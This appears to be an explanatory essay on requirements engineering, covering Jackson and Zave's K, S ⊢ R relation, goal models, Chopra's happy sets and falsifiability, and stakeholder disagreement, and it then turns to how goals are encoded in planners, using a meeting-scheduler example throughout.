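# Encoded goals and stakeholder requirements: why a system's objectives are not what its stakeholders require

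## Requirements, specifications and the environment they describe

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Its practitioners find out what people want changed in the world, write it down, and work out how a computer would have to behave to bring about the change. The system's stakeholders are the people or organizations whose wants it should serve and who may judge its results. Many systems also have an encoded goal, which is an objective that someone has put into them, such as a goal condition for a planner, a reward function for a trained agent, or a written instruction for an agent built on a language model. If a system reaches its encoded goal, have its stakeholders got what they required?

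Requirements engineers have used the automatic meeting scheduler as a stock example since the 1990s. Suppose an organiser wants to meet five colleagues for an hour next week. The program searches all six calendars, picks an hour that is free in every one, and emails an invitation to each colleague. Its encoded goal might be that the chosen hour is free in all six calendars and the five invitations have been sent. Once this condition holds, the program stops. The organiser, however, wanted a meeting that the people she needs could attend. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out most of the vocabulary needed to state exactly how what she wanted relates to the program's condition.

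### Machine and environment

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the word "machine" for the hardware and software that the developers build. They avoid "system" because some writers use it for the computer alone, while others include its users and everything around them. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines the environment as the part of the world with which the machine will interact and in which people will observe and evaluate its effects. A lift controller's environment includes the shaft, doors, motor, buttons and passengers. The scheduler's environment includes the colleagues, their other commitments and the meeting rooms. It also includes the calendar software, because the boundary between machine and environment depends partly on what already exists and what the developers still have to build.

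In this framework, a requirement is a condition on the environment, and one can state it without mentioning the machine. "The people the organiser needs can attend" is true or false of six people and a room, regardless of which program or secretary arranged the meeting. In her own account of the work, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is more than the most important thing, "it is the only thing".

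The machine and the environment affect each other only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. The scheduler and its environment share the calendar entries and the mail. The scheduler controls the invitations, because it alone sends them, and the colleagues control the entries they make for their own appointments. The scheduler has no access to a dentist's appointment that someone never entered, the moment when a colleague opens the mail, or the walk to the meeting room. Jackson observes that customers usually care about things some way down the causal chain from the machine. The organiser, for example, cares about people being able to come, but the scheduler can work only with entries and messages.

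Jackson and Zave use two grammatical moods to classify descriptions of the environment. An indicative statement describes how the environment is, or will be, regardless of what the machine does. An optative statement expresses a wish about the environment that the machine should make true. For example, "the colleagues keep their calendars up to date" is indicative and "everyone required can attend" is optative. Jackson and Zave rely on context, not wording alone, to show the mood, partly because a successful installation turns the wishes into facts and the sentences would otherwise have to be rewritten. Van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that engineers can negotiate or weaken optative statements but not indicative ones.

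Indicative statements have to describe the environment as it will be with the machine running in it, and Jackson warns that human habits are hard to predict under those conditions. If a team learns that the scheduler fills every empty hour, its members may start blocking out their afternoons. An engineer's description of how they kept their calendars before the scheduler arrived would then no longer be true.

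### The relation K, S ⊢ R

Zave and Jackson brought these pieces together in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Its definitions are still in use in teaching, for example in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a course. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, gives their central relation in the form

K, S ⊢ R

which reads: the domain assumptions and the specification together entail the requirements. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of K.) On the scheduler the symbols come out as follows.

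- **R**, the requirements, is the set of optative conditions on the environment. Everyone required can attend the meeting.
- **K**, the domain assumptions, is the set of indicative statements on which the engineer relies. Calendars are up to date, and people read their mail.
- **S**, the specification, describes how the machine is to behave at its boundary with the environment. Choose a slot that is free in all calendars, and send mail announcing it.
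- **⊢** means that anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R from them.

By S, the program picks a slot that is free in every calendar. By K, the calendars are up to date, so nobody has another commitment then. By S, each person also gets a message with the time, and by K, each person reads it. Everyone required is therefore free at the chosen time and knows about it.

That does not yet establish R. A colleague who is free at ten and knows about the meeting may be in another city. To conclude that colleagues can attend, the engineer must also assume that people who are free and informed can get to the room or join from where they are. S is also unworkable unless the six calendars have a free hour in common, so the engineer must assume that too. This is why Jackson insists that K and S entail R, meaning that R must follow from what is written down, with no further knowledge of the world. If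 "K and S, therefore R" merely happened to be true, it would be another fact about the environment and would belong in K.

Jackson and Zave give three rules that a specification must follow but a requirement need not. A specification may refer only to parts of the environment that are shared with the machine, which rules out "everyone can attend". It may constrain only what the machine directly controls, which rules out "colleagues enter all their appointments". Its conditions may depend only on what has already happened, which rules out "choose the slot that nobody will later cancel", because no program could evaluate that at the time of choosing. A programmer can implement a specification that follows these rules without knowing anything about meetings.

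Jackson and Zave's example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance shows how an engineer gets from a requirement to a specification. The zoo requires that the number of entries, m, never exceed the number of coins inserted, n. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. But it cannot detect entries, so m ≤ n cannot serve as a specification. The engineer can derive one from two facts about the mechanism: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. If the machine keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, m will therefore never exceed n, provided that the lock acts before the next visitor pushes.

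Some requirements depend on information the machine cannot get. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is clear and easy to formalise, but a machine with ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can satisfy it without changes to the lift.

Software that meets its specification can be relied on to meet the stakeholders' requirements only if K, the set of assumptions about the environment, is true. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a building whose door opens to a valid password, so that only authorised people get in. The software may work as specified and still let in strangers if password holders share their passwords. He adds that the same software might do well in an office and fail entirely in a home for the elderly, where residents share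 passwords because they cannot remember them. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a false assumption may have contributed to a serious incident at Warsaw airport, when an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic depended on the wheels turning if and only if the plane was moving along the runway, but a plane that aquaplanes moves without its wheels turning.

Van Lamsweerde also separates the assumptions in K by how far an engineer can rely on them. Some are properties of the world that hold whatever anyone does, such as the fact that one person cannot sit in two rooms at once. Others, such as the assumption that people read their mail, are what he calls expectations, demands on people that the machine cannot enforce. Somebody may have to support an expectation by other means, such as an office rule about checking mail before noon.

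### Goal models

Zave and Jackson's relation starts from a finished set of requirements, R, but stakeholders' initial statements tend to be incomplete or inconsistent. To get from these statements to R, engineers often use a goal model, a diagram that breaks goals into sub-goals. Replacing a goal with sub-goals that are meant to achieve it is called refinement. In an AND refinement all the sub-goals are necessary, while in an OR refinement any one of them is enough.

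Dalpiaz, Souza and Mylopoulos, in *The Many Faces of Operationalization in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, draw a small model for a meeting scheduler. Their version collects timetables from the participants and also has to find a room. In outline it looks like this:

```
Schedule a meeting                      AND
├── Collect timetables                  OR
│   ├── a person collects them
│   └── the system collects them
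├── Find a free room                    OR
│   ├── assume that rooms are free
│   └── the system finds a room
└── Choose a time                       OR
    ├── a person chooses
    └── the system chooses
```

Scheduling a meeting requires all three jobs on the middle level, and each job can be done in two ways. Refinement stops at the leaves, which need no further breaking down. Most of the leaves in this tree are functions that a person or the system can carry out. One is a domain assumption that rooms are always free, and if it holds, the designers need not build anything to find one. In terms of K, S ⊢ R, the root is the requirement R, the functions assigned to the system go into the specification S, and the assumptions go into K.

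Three choices with two options each would give eight designs. Dalpiaz and colleagues mark one pair of leaves as conflicting, because timetables collected by a person may not be in a form the system can process. A person therefore cannot collect the timetables if the system is to choose, which removes two combinations and leaves six. A goal model thus describes a space of solutions, and for ordinary software the designers pick one before they build.

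Writers in the field differ on how goals relate to requirements. Chopra notes that van Lamsweerde treats a requirement as a goal for which a single active component is responsible, whereas Mylopoulos and his co-workers represent requirements directly as goals. In both usages, goals are statements that people write and discuss during design. A goal inside a running program is a different kind of object, even when it has the same wording.

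### Self-adaptive systems

A self-adaptive system can change its own behaviour while it is running, in response to changes in its environment. *RELAX*, a 2009 paper on a requirements language for such systems, cites cars, telecommunications and environmental monitoring as areas where software must run continuously, even under adverse conditions. In *The requirements problem for adaptive systems*, Jureta, Borgida and colleagues define adaptiveness in terms of requirements, so that an adaptive system can detect when its behaviour violates one or more of them. Engineers are interested in goal models at runtime because K, S ⊢ R relies on domain assumptions that may stop being true after installation. A program that contains only S has no record of what S was for or of any other way to achieve it, whereas a goal model records both. Dalpiaz and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the scheduler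 logs the success or failure of each function and a controller passes the results up the tree. If scheduling fails too often, say in more than 2% of cases in a month, the controller can try another branch of an OR refinement. For instance, when participants ignore the automatic requests for their timetables, it can hand the collection to a person, but because of the conflict it must then hand over the choice of a time as well. Martin Feather and colleagues proposed this use of OR alternatives in 1998, and Chopra disputes that a system may switch between them on its own.

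### Stated and actual requirements

The R in the formula is a written statement, and it may be badly written. Jackson attributes one class of system failures to engineers failing to identify the "true requirements" correctly, or expressing them obscurely. An actual requirement is a condition on the environment that stakeholders would hold the system to, whether or not anyone has written it down. A stated requirement is what someone wrote or said, and it may omit or distort the actual one. (Some papers call the stated version simply "the requirements" and the actual one "intent".) Suppose the organiser asks for "an hour next week when all six of us are free", and the scheduler books Sunday at six in the morning, when every calendar is empty. If she would reject the booking, her actual requirement included a condition about reasonable hours that her request left out.

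A single word can also introduce distortion. "Attend", for example, may or may not cover a colleague who listens in by telephone. Jackson proposes writing down, for each basic term, a rule for recognising what it refers to, which he calls a designation. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson counts this among the causes of the accident, and thinks that an explicit designation of "valve shut" would have made the mistake harder to make.

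Easterbrook explains that engineers check a system in two ways. The first is verification, in which they check that the program meets its specification and that the specification would satisfy the stated requirements if the stated assumptions hold. If the specification is precise enough, a computer could in principle compare the program with it. The second is validation, in which engineers check whether they found the right requirements and assumptions. They have to go back to the stakeholders more than once for this, because people who see an early version of a system usually think of new things they would like it to do.

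## What makes something a stakeholder's requirement

Engineers who ask stakeholders whether they have found the right requirements assume that the question has a correct answer. Chopra thinks researchers have worked mostly on modelling requirements and deriving specifications from them, and much less on what a requirement is. His account covers which requirements an engineer has to meet and what a statement must be like to count as a requirement.

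### Happy sets and designated sets

Chopra supposes that a stakeholder who wants something has a contract with the engineer who will build it. A happy set is a set of requirements that, if the system meets them all, covers the stakeholder's minimum requirements. By "minimum" he means that once the system meets a happy set, the stakeholder cannot hold the engineer liable for breach of the contract.

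He gives two abstract examples, which the meeting scheduler can illustrate. In the first, the stakeholder says that the system must meet at least one of r0 and r1. Let r0 be "every meeting has a room that holds everyone" and r1 be "every meeting has a video link for everyone". The happy sets are then {r0}, {r1} and {r0, r1}. The empty set is not happy, because a meeting with neither a room nor a link is no use to the organiser.

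In the other example, r0 is compulsory and r1 is optional. Let r0 now be "everyone required can attend" and r1 be "the meeting is in the morning". The happy sets are {r0} and {r0, r1}. The set {r1} is not happy, because a morning meeting that someone required cannot attend falls short of the minimum.

The designated set is the happy set that the engineer chooses to build for. It is the R in K, S ⊢ R, and all its members have the same status, so an engineer who designates {r0, r1} must treat morning meetings as compulsory. The engineer may instead designate {r0} alone. The organiser would prefer the larger set, but Chopra considers both choices legitimate because the organiser left the decision to the engineer when she called r1 optional.

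A goal model can contain several happy sets, or none. An OR refinement with two sub-goals has three, as does "one of r0 and r1". Some models also include soft goals, such as low cost or efficiency, which have no sharp test of achievement and help people compare alternatives. Suppose that video links are cheap but lead to poor discussion, while rooms cost more and lead to good discussion. The model shows both alternatives, but Chopra would find no happy set in it, because nobody has said which trade-off the organiser accepts. If she says that she wants rooms, there is one happy set, which the engineer could not have worked out from the diagram.

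### Requirements that can visibly fail

Chopra calls a requirement satisfiable if someone watching the environment can tell that the system has met it, at least in a particular instance, and falsifiable if they can tell that the system has violated it. He calls a requirement vague if it is neither. (Logicians use "satisfiable" differently, for a statement that could be true.) Chopra's test cases come from a system that handles purchase orders.

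| Requirement | Can an observer see it met? | Can an observer see it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Order goods within two days of an authorised request | Yes, for each request | Yes |
| Do so in 60% of instances | No | No |
| Do so in 60% of instances each month | Yes | Yes |
| Order goods as soon as possible | No | No |
| Order goods eventually | Yes, for each request | No |

He writes the two-day requirement as

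∀(x, t, t′) requested(x, t) ∧ ¬ordered(x, t′) → diff(t′, t) < 2D

Here x is some goods, t is the time of the request, t′ is any time the observer looks, and D is a day. The predicate ordered(x, t′) is true if someone has ordered the goods by t′. If the goods are still not on order at t′, then t′ must be less than two days after the request. Suppose a request goes in on Monday at nine and the observer looks on Wednesday at ten. If nobody has ordered the goods, the left side of the arrow is true, but the right side is false because 49 hours have passed. That one observation shows that the system has violated the requirement. Prompt orders cannot show that the requirement will always be met, because there may always be another request, so Chopra speaks of satisfaction only instance by instance.

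"60% of instances" fails on both counts because it does not specify which instances to include. If the department is on time with 40 of its first 100 orders and then with all of the next 50, its rate rises from 40% to 60% (90 of 150). Later delays can likewise bring a good rate back below the target. Adding "each month" specifies the instances, so a month with 50 orders needs 30 on time. Chopra points out that an IEEE standard on requirements contains a requirement much like the version without a time period, and would classify it as verifiable.

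With "as soon as possible", an observer who sees an order go out after three hours has no way to say whether that was soon enough. (The RELAX language gives such phrases a meaning in fuzzy logic, as degrees of satisfaction, but Chopra replies that nobody knows which degree would content the stakeholder.)

"Eventually" is a different case, because it has a precise meaning:

∀(x, t) ∃t′ requested(x, t) → ordered(x, t′)

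The requirement is that for every request there is some time t′ at which the goods are on order. An observer who sees the order go out knows that the system has met the requirement for that request. An observer who has seen no order after a week, or even a year, knows only that t′ has not come yet, because somebody could still place the order later. Chopra thinks of a requirement as a line between legal and illegal states of the environment, but a requirement that something happen "eventually" makes no state illegal.

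Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, reach a related result for testers who can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its workings. They connect the requirements on behaviour over time that a tester can refute in finite time with safety properties. Any violation of a safety property shows up within some finite stretch of behaviour, so the two-day limit is a safety property and "eventually" is not. Torabi Dashti and Basin also note that extra information about a system can make more requirements refutable, which limits Chopra's claim. An observer who has only the record of requests and orders cannot refute "eventually". But if the goods are a particular painting and the observer knows it has burned, the observer can say that nobody will ever buy it.

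Chopra wants falsifiable requirements because they make engineers accountable. If a stakeholder asks for goods to be ordered "quickly", an engineer who decides that this means two days has made a business decision that belongs to the stakeholder. If a requirement cannot visibly fail, the engineer could build nothing and the stakeholder could never show a violation. Chopra thinks this is worse than an impossible requirement, such as a room that is both below 18°C and at least 18°C, because an engineer would probably come back and ask about an impossible one. He replaces vague terms with a number or a rule. "High throughput" becomes at least 200 outstanding requests serviced per day, "fairly" becomes first come, first served, and an "unduly long" wait for a licence becomes more than five days.

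A number may not capture what a stakeholder wants, however. Jureta (2008), in *Essays in Information Management*, discusses a customer who wants flight booking to be convenient. People can say how convenient a system is, but they have no common scale and often disagree. An engineer may therefore approximate convenience by the number of screens in the booking process. In Jureta's view, this approximation is justified only for the project at hand and only on the information available so far. If customers turn out to mind the length of the form rather than the number of screens, the approximation is no longer justified. A system could then have fewer than five screens, as required, and its users could still find it inconvenient.

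By 2019 Chopra no longer demanded that requirements be falsifiable. In *Requirements Engineering as Science in the Small*, Singh and Chopra require specifications to be verifiable and falsifiable, but write that requirements are "not conducive" to these criteria. Their example is a lift that must safely carry at least eight passengers. An engineer might specify that the lift does not move when its load exceeds 680 kg, and seeing it move with 700 kg aboard would refute the claim that it meets the specification. Whether the specification makes the lift safe depends on how one interprets "safely", and Singh and Chopra would use empirical methods such as ethnographic studies to find out what stakeholders need. This is easier to accept than Chopra's 2012 position that an unfalsifiable demand is not a requirement at all, however much the stakeholder insists on it. By that standard, the passengers'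 wish for a safe lift would not be a requirement until someone stated it in a testable form, such as the 680 kg limit. Falsifiability works better as a standard for stated requirements, which people have to be able to enforce, than as a test of whether a want exists.

### Optional wishes, missing deadlines and alternatives

Chopra's designated set has no room for optional or preferred requirements. Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner (2008) had argued in *Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering* that Zave and Jackson's framework was incomplete without both. In his thesis version of the argument, Jureta objects that K, S ⊢ R makes every requirement compulsory and satisfaction all or nothing. Suppose stakeholders need a response within two seconds and prefer faster ones. One specification leads to responses in under a second and another to responses in under half a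 second. Both entail the requirement, so the formula gives no reason to choose between them, although anyone would take the faster system, all else being equal.

Jureta defines a requirement as compulsory if the stakeholders cannot accept a specification that ignores it, and as optional otherwise. A preference is a ranking of two or more alternatives. The engineer's task is to find a specification that meets the compulsory requirements, meets as many optional ones as feasible, and satisfies the preferences as well as possible. In *The Logic of Requirements*, Mylopoulos describes this as an optimal planning problem and gives "Prefer morning meetings" as an example of a preference.

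Stakeholders' preferences do not always determine which design is best. In *Techne*, a paper on a modelling language for requirements problems, Jureta, Borgida and colleagues consider an online music player that must earn revenue. The firm can fund a free player with advertisements or restrict the player to paying subscribers. The stakeholders prefer a subscribers-only player, but they also have an optional requirement that new users reach the music in an average of three clicks. The free player makes this possible because nobody has to register. Each design therefore offers the stakeholders something that the other does not. Jureta and colleagues compare the two designs in a table but do not choose between them. A rule for choosing has to come from outside the modelling language.

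Chopra agrees that preferences help stakeholders choose among requirements, but denies that they belong among the requirements once somebody has chosen. He argues that to find out whether a design meets an optional requirement, the engineer has to solve the problem as if that requirement were compulsory. The designated set merely records which requirements the engineer treated this way. This describes engineering correctly, but it overlooks a difference that matters to the stakeholder. If two systems both meet {r0}, the organiser is plainly better off with the one that also finds morning slots. The two positions fit together if the preferences rank happy sets and the engineer uses the ranking to pick one. Chopra's contract then sets the minimum below which the stakeholder has a complaint, and the ranking shows how far a system exceeds it.

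Chopra's rejection of "eventually" also conflicts with common practice. He acknowledges that Zave and Jackson, and Letier and van Lamsweerde, ban the word from specifications but allow it in stakeholder requirements. In KAOS, a widely used method for modelling goals, one of the standard patterns is the "achieve" goal, which requires that if one condition holds now, another will hold at some later time. Engineers have good reason to write such goals, because a verification program can check a model of the purchasing system for paths on which a request never leads to an order. The program can therefore detect a violation of "eventually" in the model, even if nobody could observe one in an office.

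Chopra accepts that such checks raise confidence in a system, although they do not guarantee how it will behave once it is running. His better reply is that the time nearly always matters to the stakeholder. Railway designers need a train to halt within a certain number of seconds of emergency braking, and traffic planners care whether a light turns green within 30 seconds or 60. A purchasing manager who asks for goods to be ordered "eventually" and complains after six months had a deadline all along but did not state it. "Eventually" can therefore be useful to a designer even though it does not fully record what the stakeholder wants.

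One can also object that "one of r0 and r1" is a single requirement with an "or" in it, so that the stakeholder has given the engineer nothing to choose between. Whether this is so depends on what the organiser meant. If m stands for a meeting, she could have meant either of these:

∀m (room(m) ∨ link(m))

∀m room(m) ∨ ∀m link(m)

The upper formula requires each meeting to have a room or a link, and the choice can vary from meeting to meeting. The lower formula requires either that every meeting has a room or that every meeting has a link. A scheduler that books a room without a link on Monday and sends a link without a room on Tuesday satisfies the upper formula but violates the lower one. It also satisfies none of the three happy sets, because neither r0 nor r1 is true of all the meetings.

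If the organiser meant the upper formula, the objection is correct. She has one compulsory requirement, and it is falsifiable because a meeting with neither a room nor a link violates it. Chopra does not discuss this reading of his example, but his theory can accommodate it. Elsewhere in the paper he treats "in normal conditions meet these requirements, in abnormal conditions meet those" as one complete requirement with two cases. An engineer who hears "one of r0 and r1" therefore has to ask whether the organiser is choosing once or for each meeting, because a running scheduler may alternate between the two only if the choice is made for each meeting.

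### Agreement, judgment or fact

Suppose the scheduler copies the subject of each meeting into the invitations, and everyone in the company can read everyone else's calendar. The organiser sets up a meeting called "Redundancies". She never thought to ask for the subject to stay private, and the engineer never thought of it either. Was privacy one of her requirements?

If an agreement between stakeholder and engineer fixes the requirements, then strictly, privacy was not one of them, because the organiser and the engineer agreed on nothing about it. She cannot hold him to it, and her complaint is a request for a change to the system. One could read the agreement as covering what both parties took for granted, and Singh and Chopra expect engineers to uncover tacit assumptions and negotiators to ask for them to be made explicit. But the organiser and the engineer may have taken different things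 for granted. He may have supposed that a company with open calendars wants openness. An agreement has the advantage that both sides can tell when the engineer has finished. Chopra uses the contract to explain the minimum a stakeholder can insist on, and it suits questions of liability better than questions about what people want.

Another answer is that the stakeholders' own judgment determines the requirements. Singh and Chopra write that the criteria for validating requirements originate with stakeholders, whose assessments are "inherently subjective". On this view, privacy was a requirement if the organiser would object to the open invitation on learning of it, and she surely would. The definition of an actual requirement as a condition that stakeholders would hold the system to fits this view. The word "would" lets the definition cover wants that nobody has stated, but it also makes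 some requirements indefinite. What the organiser objects to may depend on when she finds out and who tells her, and on some points she may have no view until she sees the result. Singh and Chopra remark that suppliers sometimes sell requirements to stakeholders, and that people may not have realised they required a lift before Otis. It is hard to say what a property owner in 1800 would have thought about not having one in her building.

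A third possibility is that the requirements depend on facts about the stakeholder's project, whether or not she knows them. A professional glossary quoted in Modern Analyst's *The Goal Is to Solve the Problem* defines a requirement as something a user needs to solve a problem or reach a goal, and people don't always know what they need. If the organiser's objective was to plan the redundancies without alarming the staff, she needed the subject to stay private from the start, even if she never discovers that staff read the invitation and began looking for other jobs. This account best explains how a stakeholder can be satisfied with a system that is failing her. However, it does not cover wants that serve no further objective, such as the organiser's dislike of invitations that address her by her first name. An engineer who feels sure of the facts can also use it to overrule what the stakeholder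 says.

The judgment account can handle the redundancies case if it uses the judgment the stakeholder would make knowing the relevant facts. She would object if she knew about the calendars and the job-hunting, so privacy was a requirement, and the decision is still hers. But this version gives the engineer no way to find out what an informed stakeholder would say, and it yields no definite requirement where she would have no settled view.

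### Whether engineers can know what stakeholders want

Both versions of the judgment account require the engineer to find out what is in a stakeholder's mind. *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, 2017) asks what follows if nobody can know another person's mental states. Suppose you see someone order coffee with a friend and conclude that she wants coffee. She may have ordered it out of courtesy because the friend wanted to talk. You can ask her and watch her, but no reproducible procedure will show whether you were right.

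Jureta lists six problems for requirements that are meant to record what people want. Nobody can verify them. They are uncertain, because they concern what people will want when the system exists. They are speculative, because stakeholders may never have experienced anything like the system. Jureta doubts, for example, that anyone in 1995 could have said whether they would like one button or two on the front of a smartphone. They can expire while engineers are building the system. They can also be distorted, if stakeholders do not say what they really think, and incomplete, if stakeholders forget something or find it too obvious to mention.

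Only the first of these depends on his premise that other minds are unknowable, which is stronger than he needs. In the coffee case, asking a few questions would usually be enough to decide what to order next time. The other five would remain even if an engineer could read the organiser's thoughts perfectly today, because some of what matters is not in her thoughts yet, or will not be there next year.

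Jureta's remedy is to treat each requirement as a hypothesis, with a record of its origin and a way for others to test it. He helped design a system that matched shippers with road hauliers. One of its main requirements was to remove the bias that brokers introduce into freight prices, which he restates as a prediction that shippers using the system will pay systematically less than brokers charged for comparable shipments. Another requirement was that customers would register their own freight, vehicles and drivers, which the team could test with a prototype and a small group of prospective customers. When some stakeholders later asked for a feature that would let the firm's staff register customers' resources for them, Jureta took this as a sign that the requirement might be expiring. He also wants engineers to spend time doing the stakeholders' work themselves, so they rely less on what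 people say in interviews.

Jureta states that his argument rests on personal experience, including work on about a dozen software products, rather than on reproducible research. His remedy also has a gap, because a fall in freight prices can confirm the prediction but cannot show that the shippers required low prices. They might have preferred to pay more for on-time delivery. Observing people with a prototype does give evidence about what they require, because they can reject it, but this is again evidence about what they want. Jureta's tests give engineers earlier and better evidence about stakeholders' minds, but engineers still have to draw conclusions about those minds.

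### When stakeholders disagree

Chopra's examples have a single stakeholder. Suppose instead that the organiser will accept any set of requirements that includes "everyone can attend this week", and one colleague will accept any set that includes "no meetings after four". The engineer can designate a set with both requirements if the six calendars share a free hour before four. If the only shared free hour starts at five, no set that the scheduler could meet is acceptable to both of them. The engineer can record the conflict in a model, for example with the relation that the Techne language has for this purpose, but somebody still has to give way. Jureta and colleagues add that stakeholders who accept the same requirements may rank them differently.

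LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the point about AI systems on a much larger scale. He borrows the economics term "principals" for the people whose interests a system might serve, including those who build it, use it or are merely affected by it. The overlap between principals' preferences shrinks rapidly as their number grows, and he argues that humanity as a whole shares no preferences specific enough to guide a system. A system can therefore be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another, and LaCroix thinks it makes no sense to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without saying with whom.

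His argument is conceptual, and he recognises that it has less force for small groups with narrow aims. Six colleagues looking for an hour when they can all meet, for example, will often find one. He attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, to an objective that was easy to formalise and a limited set of direct stakeholders. For general-purpose systems with many kinds of users, he concludes that institutions have to keep negotiating whose interests count and how the people affected can contest the result.

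Disagreement affects the three accounts of a requirement differently. An agreement can produce one set of requirements for everybody, but only the parties to it have a say, and the colleague whose calendar the scheduler reads was not a party to the organiser's contract with the engineer. If judgments or needs fix the requirements, the colleague has requirements of his own, and the scheduler may meet one person's requirements but not the other's. LaCroix criticises the usual training of AI models on human feedback because it aims at people's average preferences and so hides such differences. An average can also suit nobody. If the organiser can only meet at five and her colleague will not stay after four, neither can use a meeting at half past four.

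## What a goal is inside a planner, a trained agent or a language-model agent

The organiser and her colleagues may disagree about what the scheduler should do, but the running program acts only on the encoded goal someone gave it. That goal is a logical condition in a planner, a function that returns numbers in reinforcement learning, and a piece of text, often with a set of automatic tests, in an agent built on a language model.

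### A goal condition in a planner

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to one where a goal condition is true. It represents each state as a list of facts. Many planners describe actions in the style of STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts it adds to the state and a list of facts it deletes. All other facts stay the same.

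Suppose the scheduler may also edit the calendars, and only two hours next week are worth considering. On Sunday at six in the morning nobody has an entry. On Tuesday at ten, one colleague does. The starting state is then

free(Sun), entry(Tue)

where free(h) means that hour h is free in all six calendars, and entry(h) means that one colleague has an entry then. The scheduler has three actions.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
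|---|---|---|---|
| clear(h): remove the entry at hour h | entry(h) | free(h) | entry(h) |
| choose(h): pick hour h for the meeting | free(h) | chosen(h) | nothing |
| send(h): mail the five invitations | chosen(h) | sent(h) | nothing |

In this notation, the scheduler's encoded goal becomes

free(h) ∧ chosen(h) ∧ sent(h), for some hour h

The planner can work backwards from this condition. Only *send* adds sent(h), and its precondition is chosen(h). Only *choose* adds chosen(h), and its precondition is free(h). For Sunday that fact is already in the starting state, so choose(Sun) followed by send(Sun) is a plan. For Tuesday the planner needs one more step, because only *clear* can add free(Tue). Leaving out the facts about Sunday, the longer plan runs like this:

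```
start          entry(Tue)
clear(Tue)     free(Tue)
choose(Tue)    free(Tue), chosen(Tue)
send(Tue)      free(Tue), chosen(Tue), sent(Tue)
```

Both plans pass the test. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that a goal of this kind only divides possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. It gives no reason to choose one successful plan over another, and no guidance when no plan succeeds. A planner that seeks the shortest plan will book Sunday at six. If the organiser rules out Sundays, it will delete her colleague's entry and book Tuesday. If she then adds that no entry may be deleted, it will find no plan. She has to think of each condition beforehand, because a fact the goal leaves out cannot make a plan fail.

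The planner also applies the test to its own list of facts, not to the environment. It adds sent(Tue) to the list while planning, before any message has been sent, and the mail server may fail later. Once the scheduler has deleted the entry, free(Tue) will be true of the calendars, but the colleague will still have to be at the dentist. The plan therefore makes one of the domain assumptions in K false, namely that the calendars are up to date.

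### What a goal implies about preferences

Wellman and Doyle argue that we cannot infer from an agent's goal that it prefers every outcome in which the goal is true to every outcome in which it is false. Their example is the hungry monkey, a familiar figure in planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get its bananas after a long wait, get poor ones, or slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse than many outcomes without them.

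They propose that a goal is a preference with all else equal. Each outcome has two parts: whether the goal proposition γ is true, and everything else, which they call the residual (r below). Then γ is a goal if

(γ, r) ≿ (¬γ, r)

for every r that can occur with both γ and ¬γ, where ≿ means "is at least as good as". For a strict goal, the outcome with γ must also be better than the one without it for at least one r.

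On this reading, the organiser prefers a meeting to no meeting if everything else is the same. The Tuesday plan also removes a colleague's entry, so her goal does not determine whether that plan's outcome is better than having no meeting and an intact calendar. She can sincerely have the goal and still be worse off after the planner achieves it than if the planner had done nothing. The Sunday and Tuesday plans also differ in their residuals, so the goal does not rank them either.

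With several goals, one outcome ranks at least as high as another if both have the same residual and the first satisfies every goal that the second satisfies. Suppose the organiser has two goals, that all six attend and that the meeting is in the morning. A morning meeting that one colleague misses satisfies only the second goal, and an afternoon meeting with everyone present satisfies only the first. To rank these two outcomes, someone must also specify how much each goal matters, much as Jureta adds preferences to K, S ⊢ R.

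Whether a proposition counts as a goal can also depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when it is raining and not to wear one otherwise. If the residual records whether it is raining, "I am wearing a raincoat" is not a goal, because the preference reverses in dry weather. If the residual records only whether she is out of the rain with a raincoat and whether she is out of the rain without one, wearing a raincoat is a goal, because one can vary the raincoat and keep the residual fixed only when it is raining. Wellman and Doyle suggest stating a more fundamental goal, such as "I am dry". The scheduler's free(h) resembles wearing the raincoat, and "everyone required can attend" resembles being dry.

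The same analysis applies to sub-goals. Wellman and Doyle prove that a combination of two propositions can be a goal even if neither is a goal on its own. A planner that splits a compound goal and pursues the parts separately may therefore pursue something undesirable. For example, clearing an hour on Tuesday inconveniences the organiser's colleague and is of no use to the organiser unless the meeting follows.

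They nevertheless recommend goals as an approximation to preferences. A goal limits the search and gives the planner a quick test for when to stop, whereas evaluating every outcome can take a great deal of computation.

### When an agent drops a goal

A classical planner finishes its plan before the agent acts. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose plans while they act and can try another if one fails. A BDI agent stores statements about the world, called beliefs, along with its goals and the plans it has started. Programmers distinguish goals-to-be, which describe a state ("all five colleagues have accepted"), from goals-to-do, which describe actions ("send five invitations"). The survey *Planning in BDI Agents* links goals-to-be with STRIPS planning.

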